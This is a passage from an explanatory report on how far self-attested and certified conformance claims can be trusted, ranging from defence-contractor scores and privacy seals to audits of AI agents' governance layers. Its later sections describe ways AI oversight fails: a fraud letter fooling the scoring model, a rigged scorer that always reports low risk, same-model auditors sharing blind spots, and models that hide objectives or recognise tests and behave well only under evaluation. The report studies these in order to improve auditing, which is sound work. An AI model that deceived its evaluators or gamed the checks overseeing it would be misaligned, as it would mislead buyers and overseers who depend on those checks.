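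That date passed without them because the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase on 13 July. Byte Back (2026) reports that officials also had to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives three reasons: the cost, the burden on small companies, and too few assessors to finish the work by November. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had put the cost of certification for a small firm at up to about $593,800.

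None of these reasons was that the suppliers' own scores had proved accurate. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reported that admission as the main result of an industry survey. MeriTalk reported that summer that 63% of contractors that had already had an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all of them had paid for outside help to prepare, and most had presumably volunteered because they expected to pass. If over a third of these companies still didn't pass the first time, those that haven't volunteered are probably doing worse.

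However, over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the suspension (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. For now, suppliers assess themselves, and the government checks a selected few.

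### accessiBe

accessiBe's claims are the closest to those that agent developers make, because the product used AI and the company said it would make other people's products conform. accessiBe advertised that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities.

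In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. According to the complaint, the plug-in had failed to make basic parts of some customers' sites comply, including menus, headings, tables and images. The Commission also accused accessiBe of presenting reviews as independent when it had connections to the reviewers. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. The order, which became final in April, bans it from claiming that its automated products can make any website comply unless it has evidence to support the claim.

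A vendor's false conformance claim spreads when its customers repeat it. If a shop installed the plug-in and told its customers that its website met WCAG, it was passing on a claim it had probably never checked. A vendor that promises "install our governance layer and your agent conforms" would create the same problem, since every customer could repeat the false claim about its own agent.

Outsiders could also see the fault in this case. Any blind visitor could find out within minutes that a menu didn't work, and the National Federation of the Blind publicly criticised the company in 2021, more than three years before the settlement.

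### The claims nobody counted

Cases like accessiBe and MORSECORP are a poor guide to how often conformance claims are false, because people hear about such claims only when they prove false.

The number of known cases is also a poor guide to how often self-attested scores are false. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP as the ninth settlement under a government initiative that began in 2021, in an industry with tens of thousands of suppliers. False scores may be rare, or they may be common but seldom exposed because few employees want to sue their employer.

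After Russian hackers got into several federal agencies in 2020 through an update to widely used software from SolarWinds, the White House told agencies to obtain signed attestations from their software suppliers. Each supplier had to declare that it followed certain secure development practices, such as keeping the systems on which it builds software separate from the rest of its network. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to validate a sample of the attestations, publish the results and consider referring failures to the Attorney General. This could have shown how often the attestations were false, but President Trump cancelled the plan in June, before it had produced any results.

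In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement. The office called the process unproven and burdensome, and argued that it had put paperwork ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form if they think the risk justifies it.

Supporters of certification can point out that a government gave up on self-attestation because it doubted that the forms made anything safer. Supporters of self-attestation can reply that the government replaced the forms with each agency's own judgement, not with auditors. The case remains unproven either way, because the scheme ended without anybody publishing how many of the attestations were true.

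### How many false claimants it takes

Suppose that 30% of the agents on the market conform to a standard and that their developers all say so. How far a buyer can trust a claim of conformance then depends on how often developers make it for agents that don't conform. If they make it for half of those agents, there are 35 false claims for every 30 true ones, and only 46% of claims are true. If they make it for 5%, there are 3.5 false claims for every 30 true ones, and 90% of claims are true.

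In general, if a share *q* of products conform and all of those claim it, and a share *f* of the rest claim it too, then

*share of claims that are true = q ÷ (q + f × (1 − q))*

| Products that conform | 5% of the rest claim it | 20% of the rest | 50% of the rest | All of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 68% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 97% | 88% | 75% | 60% |

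In the top row, only one agent in ten conforms, as might happen under a demanding standard. Even if 95% of the developers whose agents don't conform are honest about it, almost a third of conformance claims will be false. A standard owner that raises its requirements without improving its checks may therefore make its badge less reliable.

The formula also helps interpret the Energy Star result. Suppose that half of the models on sale in those three categories had the label, and that the inspectors' samples were typical. About 79% of all models would then have met the standard, so 79% of the labels would have been true even if manufacturers had labelled every model. The actual figure of 98% means that only about 4% of the models that fell short had the label. The manufacturers therefore seem to have been honest, but the standard was also easy to meet.

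### Why DVD players did better than privacy policies

A false claim about a DVD player was easy to discover. A competitor could buy the player in a shop, plug it into a power meter and read off a single number, and had good reason to complain if that number was too high. The manufacturer could then lose a label that shoppers looked for, and lose sales as a result.

Deterrence requires that false claims be both easy to detect and penalised. Under Safe Harbor, discovering a false membership claim took a minute, but the companies that made one faced almost no consequences. Defence suppliers faced penalties, but their false claims were harder to detect. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million, but nobody outside the company could see its network, and the government learned the truth from a consultant's report and a whistleblower.

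Safe Harbor claims could also become false over time. Membership expired every year, but the claim of membership stayed on a company's website until someone deleted it. A DVD player's standby power use doesn't change from month to month. The problem is worse for AI agents, because a developer can replace an agent's underlying model overnight.

Claims about agents can fall into either group. "Asks a person before any refund above 200 euros" is like the DVD-player claims, because a competitor can test it by opening an account and requesting a refund of 250 euros. "Keeps its signing keys in protected hardware" is much more like MORSECORP's score, because outsiders can't easily check it. It is reasonable to rely on self-attestation for the refund claim but not for the key claim, even if both are requirements of the same level.

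### Checking a sample of agent claims

No one has yet tested conformance claims about agents the way the EPA's inspectors tested claims about printers, though it wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers would list every conformance claim they could find in registers and on developers' websites on a given day, and pick 100 at random. They would then obtain the advertised version of each product, preferably as ordinary customers, and run the tests themselves.

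Each claim would then go into one of five groups: true, false, expired, true only for a narrower scope than advertised, or undecidable. The groups matter because their remedies differ. Expired claims need automatic expiry dates, which cost almost nothing, while false claims might need auditors.

A sample of 100 is enough to tell a good scheme from a bad one.

| True claims out of 100 | Likely share among all claims (95% confidence) | What a standard owner might do |
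|---|---|---|
| 95 | 89% to 98% | Keep self-attestation and repeat the check every year |
| 80 | 71% to 87% | Require certification where mistakes are expensive, such as paying refunds |
| 50 | 40% to 60% | Stop accepting claims that nobody independent has checked |

The researchers should also test perhaps 50 agents whose developers make no claim, because it was the comparison with unlabelled printers and monitors that revealed how easy the Energy Star standard was. They could use GAO's method too, submitting an invented agent that obviously fails the tests to see whether it gets onto the register.

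The EPA's inspectors spent $489,338, including staff costs, on testing 75 models, or about $6,500 each. At that price, testing 150 agents would cost just under $1 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because agents are harder to test than printers. However, a single standard may have so few claimants that researchers could check all of them. Microsoft's conformance page, for example, listed only four outside organisations.

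Refusals threaten the result more than cost does. Suppose that 30 of the 100 developers won't provide access and that 66 of the other 70 claims turn out to be true. The measured rate would be 94%, but if those 30 refused because they knew they would fail, the true rate for the sample is 66%. If every claimant had to supply a working copy for random checks, as suggested earlier, a developer who refused would have to take the badge down.

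## Whether certifiers paid by their clients report the truth

A standard owner that found many false claims would probably turn to certifiers, even though developers choose and pay them. Supporters of certification think professional rules, accreditation and fear of damage to their reputation keep certifiers honest, while sceptics think developers are paying only for the appearance of an independent check.

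To find out whether certifiers report the truth, somebody has to repeat their work and compare the results. A group of economists did this for audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

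The court foresaw the conflict of interest and set sensible limits. Auditors have to requalify every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file false reports. These limits didn't help much. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

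Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
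- The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeats backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

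Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting these checks. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
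| Readings within the limit, according to the backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, at least a third of the auditors' reports of compliance were false (28.8 ÷ 84.5). The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

For soot and dust, auditors working under the old rules reported 93% of plants within the limit, with 73% in the narrow band just below it. Backchecks put only 19% in that band and found 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have been inventing figures that would pass without looking too good, rather than recording the results of plants that aimed for the band to save money. A standard owner could watch for the same pattern in agent tests. If the pass mark is 90 and most certified agents score 91, somebody should repeat a few of the tests.

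Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading under the new rules than under the old, so the new rules didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the average difference. When Duflo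 and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### What carries over to AI agents

The experiment shows that auditors who pass almost everybody may report far more honestly when their incentives change. It can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy pay began, but this is only a hint that the pay mattered, since something else could have changed at the same time.

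Pollution is also easier to measure consistently than an agent's behaviour. Two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar figures, but two honest testers who try to talk a refund agent out of €900 may get different results because they use different tricks. Backchecks would therefore sometimes cast doubt on a certifier that had done nothing wrong, unless both testers had to use the same set of attacks. Results could also differ because the developer changed the model between the two visits.

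The plants had no other regulator to go to, either. If a voluntary standard for agents started assigning certifiers, a developer with something to hide could choose a different standard. Everyone involved already thought Gujarat's audits were bad, so a third is a poor guess for the share of false passes among agent certificates. Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for third-party audits have the same basic conflict of interest, but they measured only this one.

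### TRUSTe and the websites it attracted

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

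| | Sites | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 94.6% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 97.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference was still significant when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. Giving an email address to one certified site led to 485 messages a week.

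Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people who deserve it least. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier hardly checks, the dubious sites apply and get in. A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

*P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)*

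In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

This makes the earlier arithmetic about false claimants look optimistic, because it assumed that every developer whose agent conforms would say so. Suppose instead that 30% of agents conform, but developers get the badge for only 20% of those and for 40% of the rest. Then only about 18% of agents with the badge conform, compared with 36% of those without it, so the furniture retailer would do better to choose an agent without one.

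TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims may be true without contradicting Edelman. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies and didn't limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so some sites probably met the rules and still behaved badly. The seal would then be accurate but narrower in scope than people assumed.

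TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. It had received 3,416 complaints about certified sites since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by turning an applicant away.

But a rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, and SiteAdvisor rated 284 of its 287 sites trustworthy. That sample is too small to show that certified sites were better than uncertified ones, but the seal clearly didn't attract a disproportionate share of bad sites. BBBOnLine accepted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and it examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. So a certifier paid by its clients can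 still be reliable. Relying on clients' fees may make strictness hard to sustain, though, since BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe, a web privacy firm, had told the public it rechecked every certified company each year, but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive expressed regret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

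The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced the following March, bans TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies and from giving clients wording that does so. TRUSTe also paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. A standard owner could have caught the missed checks much earlier by asking for the date of each client's last review.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused it of faking much of the process. DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former client, based the article partly on a leaked spreadsheet of links to draft audit reports. Three of the allegations bear directly on whether anyone independent did any checking:

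- The reports were nearly identical. Of 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, in the part that should describe the individual client.
- Somebody had written the conclusions in advance. Some drafts already had the auditor's tests, results and verdict, although the client hadn't yet described its systems.
- Clients could publish a "trust page" full of security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver's employer, according to the article, never had more than half of the measures on its page.

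DeepDelver also alleges that over 99% of Delve's recent clients went through just two audit firms, which approved whatever they received. If so, a firm that started failing Delve's clients would have risked losing hundreds of them at once, which is much stronger pressure than one client can apply.

Delve denies wrongdoing. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve called the templates "starting points only" and said that overlap between reports is normal when clients adopt the same controls.

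That is a fair answer to the first allegation, since hundreds of small software companies might well describe their security software in the same words. It is a weaker answer to the second, because an auditor's results should depend on what the auditor found. DeepDelver reports that all 259 reports covering a period of operation state that the client had no significant changes in key staff or their roles. Even if each company had a 99% chance of a period without such changes, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7% (0.99²⁵⁹). At 95%, it would be about one in 600,000.

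However, Delve has described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could in principle have replaced the default text before signing. DeepDelver also has a motive to blame Delve, because they have admitted that their own employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet about it.

The allegations drew several responses, but none was a finding on the reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says that the start-up programme Y Combinator asked Delve to leave in early April. Development Corporate, a consultancy, reports that one of the accused audit firms denied any affiliation with Delve. In the post *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Oliver wants the AICPA to police the use of its SOC 2 logo, whether or not these allegations are accurate.

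According to DeepDelver, many large customers never opened the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The trust page listed a test that had never taken place, and the company lost several deals while it struggled to answer such questions. Those customers learned more by asking for one underlying document than the others did from the report.

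### Six remedies

People who want more honest certifiers have proposed at least six remedies. The table lists the support for each from the cases above and from its advocates.

| Remedy | Support |
|---|---|
| Assigning certifiers to clients | Experimental, but only as part of the Gujarat package |
| Paying them a fixed fee from a pool | The same, although the plants didn't supply the money |
| Backchecks | The same, plus a tentative sign of a separate effect |
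| Publishing failure rates | Argument |
| A regulator of auditors | Argument, and the example of financial auditing |
| A ban on consulting | Argument, and long use in ISO's rules |

Random assignment of certifiers, fixed fees paid from a pool, and repeat tests depend on each other. If a developer can still choose its certifier, a certifier still gains business by being lenient, even if the fee comes from a pool. If the fee is fixed and nobody repeats the tests, the certifier earns most by doing as little as possible. If the fee is too low to cover the work, even a randomly assigned certifier will cut corners.

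Backchecks are particularly effective against certifiers, because a certifier signs many reports. If someone repeats 20% of the tests, a developer that lies once has a one-in-five chance of exposure. For a certifier that signs *n* false reports, the chance that at least one of them gets a backcheck is

*1 − 0.8ⁿ*

which is 67% for five false reports and 89% for ten. A certifier also has more to lose than a two-person developer, since losing its accreditation would cost it all its clients. The tentative evidence for a separate effect comes from firms in Gujarat that had recently had a backcheck at a plant under the old rules. Their reports on such plants became more accurate, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

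For agents, the standard owner could run the pool. Suppose that 50 developers each pay in €16,000, that an audit costs €15,000 (the invented figure from earlier), and that a backcheck, which repeats the agent tests, costs €5,000. The pool of €800,000 would pay for 50 audits and ten backchecks, so each developer would pay about 7% more than it does now. The standard owner would have to draw from certifiers that know the kind of agent being audited. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business.

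In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so they did not test whether companies would keep paying into it if they might be assigned a strict auditor.

Buyers could also pay for the audit. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. If the small developer from earlier had 40 customers, they could split a €15,000 audit for €375 each, but each customer would rather let the others pay for it.

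Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They would also make people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. These precautions are reasonable but argued from principle, and disclosure alone does not change an auditor's incentive to please the client who pays it.

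Failure rates are easy to publish but also easy to misread, since a certifier may fail many applicants because it is strict or because it attracts bad ones. TRUSTe had a fairly high failure rate of 12%, but the sites it certified were worse than average. A failure rate of zero is more informative, at least when the certifier has hundreds of clients. DeepDelver says that Delve boasted of never having failed an audit, which should have worried its clients more than it reassured them. A better figure to publish would be the share of each certifier's passes that a backcheck overturned, because it depends less on who applied.

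A regulator of auditors would go further. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Their model is the PCAOB, which was created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies. They also suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality, though if most of the money came from AI companies, the assessors would depend on the companies whose audits they were assessing. Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to revoke accreditation is not enough. Its regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common because nobody routinely repeated the measurements.

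ISO/IEC 42006 already bans certifiers from consulting for their clients, while AIUC-1 allows the same organisation to help a client and certify it. The argument for a ban is that people judge their own advice leniently. Gujarat's audit rules required auditors to recommend pollution controls to the plants they measured. The experiment there kept that requirement, and false reports still fell sharply. Auditors therefore seem able to give some advice and still report honestly, as long as they aren't selling it.

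### Independence from more than the client's money

A certifier can have no financial ties to a developer and still miss what the developer missed. Certifiers increasingly use AI to test AI, and Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditing agent built on the same model as the agent it audits tends to have the same blind spots. They propose grading the independence of an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

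- Who controls the auditor? A company that reviews itself gets 0, and one that uses a second internal team gets 1. An outside firm that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone else appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access.
- How much technology do the auditor and the agent share, such as the model, the tools and the hosting? The less they share, the higher the grade.
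- Who could have altered the evidence? The agent's own account gets 0, and logs that the provider controls get 1. Higher grades require records that even the provider couldn't change later or, at the top, couldn't have invented in the first place.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, technology and evidence. Suppose that Northgate, the invented certifier, tests Corran's refund agent with a testing agent that runs on the same model, and relies on Corran's own logs. It gets 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is 0. If the standard owner assigned Northgate and paid it from a pool, the control grade would rise to 3, but the overall grade would still be 0. Northgate could improve the overall grade by using a different company's model or having its staff repeat the important checks themselves, and by getting records from someone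 other than Corran.

The argument for the second question is partly mathematical. Suppose that the agent and the testing agent each miss a fraudulent letter with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

If each misses 20% of such letters and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 20%, and the testing agent adds nothing. Using more testing agents of the same kind doesn't help much, because with a correlation of 0.5 between them, any number is worth less than two independent ones.

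Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a model, not from real audits, and depends on values they chose, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. There is better evidence that AI judges' verdicts are correlated. A study they cite found that nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth only about two independent votes. So even a certifier that avoids the developer's model may get a less independent check than it expects.

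The weakest-link rule is severe enough to give Northgate's audit the same 0 as a developer's review of itself, although Northgate's staff would surely catch some problems that the developer would miss. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades, not just the lowest. Even all three grades don't show whether the auditor tested anything that matters to the buyer. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

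## What a passed conformance test says about an agent's behaviour

Even an honest, independent certifier can report only what its tests measure. Most conformance tests for agents measure whether the governance layer follows its specification, but many buyers will take a pass as a sign that the agent is safe. Researchers disagree about whether any test now available could justify that conclusion. It is also unclear how long a result remains valid once the developer starts changing the agent.

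### Three things a claim can be about

When our furniture retailer sees the word "conformant" beside a refund agent, it could take the word to describe any of three things.

| What the claim is about | What it would mean | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The governance layer | The software applies its rules as the specification requires | A pass in the conformance suite |
| The agent | The model, with its prompts and tools, doesn't pay fraudsters or leak data | Attacks by testers, and records of what the agent has done |
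| The deployment | The retailer has set sensible limits, and somebody answers the approval requests | An inspection of the retailer's own settings and routines |

Standard owners sometimes blur the distinction between what software supports and what people do with it. A table from Microsoft matches its toolkit's Standard level to the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, because the software can return STEP_UP and DEFER decisions that developers connect to a person. A test can check that the software handles those decisions correctly, but not that anyone at the company using it reviews them. Microsoft does call the table indicative and leaves the legal question to the buyer's lawyers.

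The governance layer can also depend on the deployment. ACGP lets operators approve simple actions locally for speed, but its *Protocol Boundaries* warns that they still need remote checks because a compromised software kit can bypass the local ones. A product could pass every test and still be easy to bypass if its operator skipped the remote checks.

### What is in a test vector

Many of ACGP's tests are *test vectors*, files that contain inputs and the output the software should produce. For a proposed action, the inputs include five scores from 0 to 1 for the agent's reasoning, the grounding of its facts, ethics, safe use of tools, and awareness of context. The software multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and subtracts the total from 1 to get a risk score.

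The software then compares the risk with the limits for the agent's governance tier. At Governance Tier 3 (GT-3), a risk of up to 0.20 gives "ok", up to 0.35 a nudge, and up to 0.50 an escalation. The software blocks anything higher.

The tests supply the five scores in a file, but in real use another language model often produces them. ACGP's *Blueprints, Traces & Evaluation* (2026) leaves the choice and accuracy of the scoring model to the developer. A pass therefore shows that the software did the sums correctly and chose the right response for the scores it was given, but not that a score of 0.90 for ethics reflects how ethically the agent behaved.

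Suppose a fraudster writes to the retailer asking for a €900 refund on a wardrobe he never bought. The table shows three ways correctly working ACGP software could handle his letter. The scores are invented, the limits are ACGP's defaults, and the weights are 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15.

| Situation | Five scores | Tier | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring model sees through the letter | 0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.40 | GT-3 | 0.495 | Escalate, so a person decides |
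| The letter fools the scoring model | 0.90 for each | GT-3 | 0.10 | OK, so the agent pays |
| The scoring model sees through the letter, but the retailer chose the lowest tier | 0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.40 | GT-0 | 0.495 | Nudge, so the agent may pay |

In the second row the agent's safeguards fail, and in the third the deployment fails, but the governance layer follows its specification in all three rows. A developer could install a scoring model that returns 0.90 for everything. The risk would then always be 0.10, which counts as "ok" even at the strictest tier, and test vectors with ready-made scores wouldn't reveal the problem. In the third row, the outcome depends on how the developer handles a nudge. One of ACGP's sample programs logs the nudge and carries out the action anyway.

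ACGP supplies fixed scores for the test so that every correct product reaches the same decision. If each product ran its own model instead, two correct products could get different results, and nobody would know which one to fail.

Other schemes make similar choices. The test tool from OpenAGP, the project behind another agent governance protocol, checks message formats, the exact bytes of the data and digital signatures. In his draft for AI Governance Verified, Hillier promises that the same evidence will always produce the same record, but adds that this determinism doesn't apply to "the AI systems being verified", which may respond differently to the same input.

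### An error in one vector

As noted earlier, ACGP's printed scoring example gives the wrong total. This makes it a useful case for judging how much to infer from a faulty test.

| Score for | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Grounding | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.1760 |
| Ethics | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.1800 |
| Tool safety | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.1840 |
| Context | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.1335 |
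| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.8860** |

The expected result in the example is 0.8825. The difference, 0.0035, is 35 times the permitted error, so rounding can't explain it.

ACGP does not seem to use a different formula either. In a second printed vector, the grounding score is unavailable, so the software has to spread that score's weight over the other four. The four weighted scores add up to 0.727, and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.80 gives 0.90875, which rounds to the printed 0.9088. A worked example elsewhere in the specification, with a total of 0.854, is also correct.

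The error would rarely change a decision. The correct risk is 0.1140 and the printed one is 0.1175. With the default limits, both lead to the same response at all six tiers. The responses would differ only if a company had set its own limit between the two values, such as 0.115.

The wrong total is in a document's example, but the tests that count are files in ACGP's code repository, so the error doesn't show that the whole suite was written carelessly. The specification also calls the repository's arithmetic test "ctq-arithmetic-001", whereas the example is called "ctq-001". ACGP's January draft contains the same wrong total, so somebody may have copied an old example into the new version. Critics of the suite should first check whether the total is also wrong in the repository's file.

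If a Model Context Protocol conformance test contradicts the written specification, the specification takes precedence and the test is considered a bug. A developer can dispute a test by citing the specification. Once a maintainer marks the test as disputed, it stops counting towards a product's rating until the dispute is resolved. ACGP's conformance rules include no such procedure.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers also require a file that lists each new mandatory or recommended requirement with its test, or with the reason it has none. They say a reviewer should be suspicious of, for example, a proposal with ten mandatory requirements and eight exclusions from testing. A similar file for an agent governance standard would also help buyers see how many requirements the conformance test does not check.

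### The audit gap

Testers can attack the agent itself, as they do for AIUC-1, and the results are much closer to what the retailer wants to know. But in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such tests cannot support the most serious safety claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had any. An auditor who reads only an agent's own log has the same difficulty.

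They call the problem the *audit gap* and measure it on a five-step scale of access:

1. Behavioural: the evaluator puts questions to the model and reads the answers.
2. Outside-the-box: the evaluator also reads the developer's documents.
3. Grey-box: the evaluator sees some of the model's inner workings, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
4. White-box: the evaluator gets the whole model, its training data and details of how the developer trained it.
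5. State-embedded: a government body inspects the model using legal powers.

For each law or guideline, *A* is the level of access that the accepted evidence assumes, and *V* is the level that independent evaluators can currently get. The audit gap is how far *V* falls below *A*. Seth and Sankarapu colour a case green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* is lower but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would require access that evaluators don't have at scale.

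Choosing *V* takes some judgement, so they apply one rule throughout. *V* is the highest level that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. Borderline cases are rated amber if a special arrangement could in principle close the gap.

They apply the scale to 21 laws, guidelines and other documents.

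| Colour | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | The EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment; California's SB-53 |
| Amber | 16 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| None | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

Seth and Sankarapu report four red cases, but they seem to have counted California's vetoed SB-1047 twice. More seriously, eight of the amber cases should be green by the paper's own definition, because they accept purely behavioural evidence, which evaluators can already collect.

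The colours seem to reflect the access someone would need to check the underlying safety claim, not the access that the accepted evidence assumes. The access needed is probably more useful to know, but the formula doesn't measure it. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the 21 against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The table is therefore more useful as a rough survey than as a measurement.

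Their main argument doesn't depend on the table, and it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept behavioural tests for bias, for robustness against specified inputs, and for showing that a model can do something. They rate Singapore's scheme highest because it mostly tests claims of this kind. Most of the retailer's questions are also of this kind, such as whether the agent pays out on a known type of scam letter.

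### What a limited test can still catch

Defenders of behavioural tests reply that a test can be worth running even if it doesn't prove an agent safe. If an agent pays out on one scam letter in 100, a tester who sends it 300 has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it pays out on none of the 300, the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

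That figure applies only to letters like the ones in the test, and only if the agent treats test letters as it treats real ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models could tell a test from real use. An agent that recognised the test could behave well for 300 letters or 300,000, so a longer test would not help. However, a single failed test disproves the claim that the agent never pays scammers, whatever is going on inside the model.

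Tests of the governance layer also catch some serious failures. One of ACGP's vectors describes an action that has a high quality score of 0.95 but would leak secrets. The software must stop it because a hard limit, which ACGP calls a tripwire, overrides the scores. A product that passes this test should also block refunds above €500, however persuasive the fraudster's letter is, if the retailer has set a tripwire at that amount.

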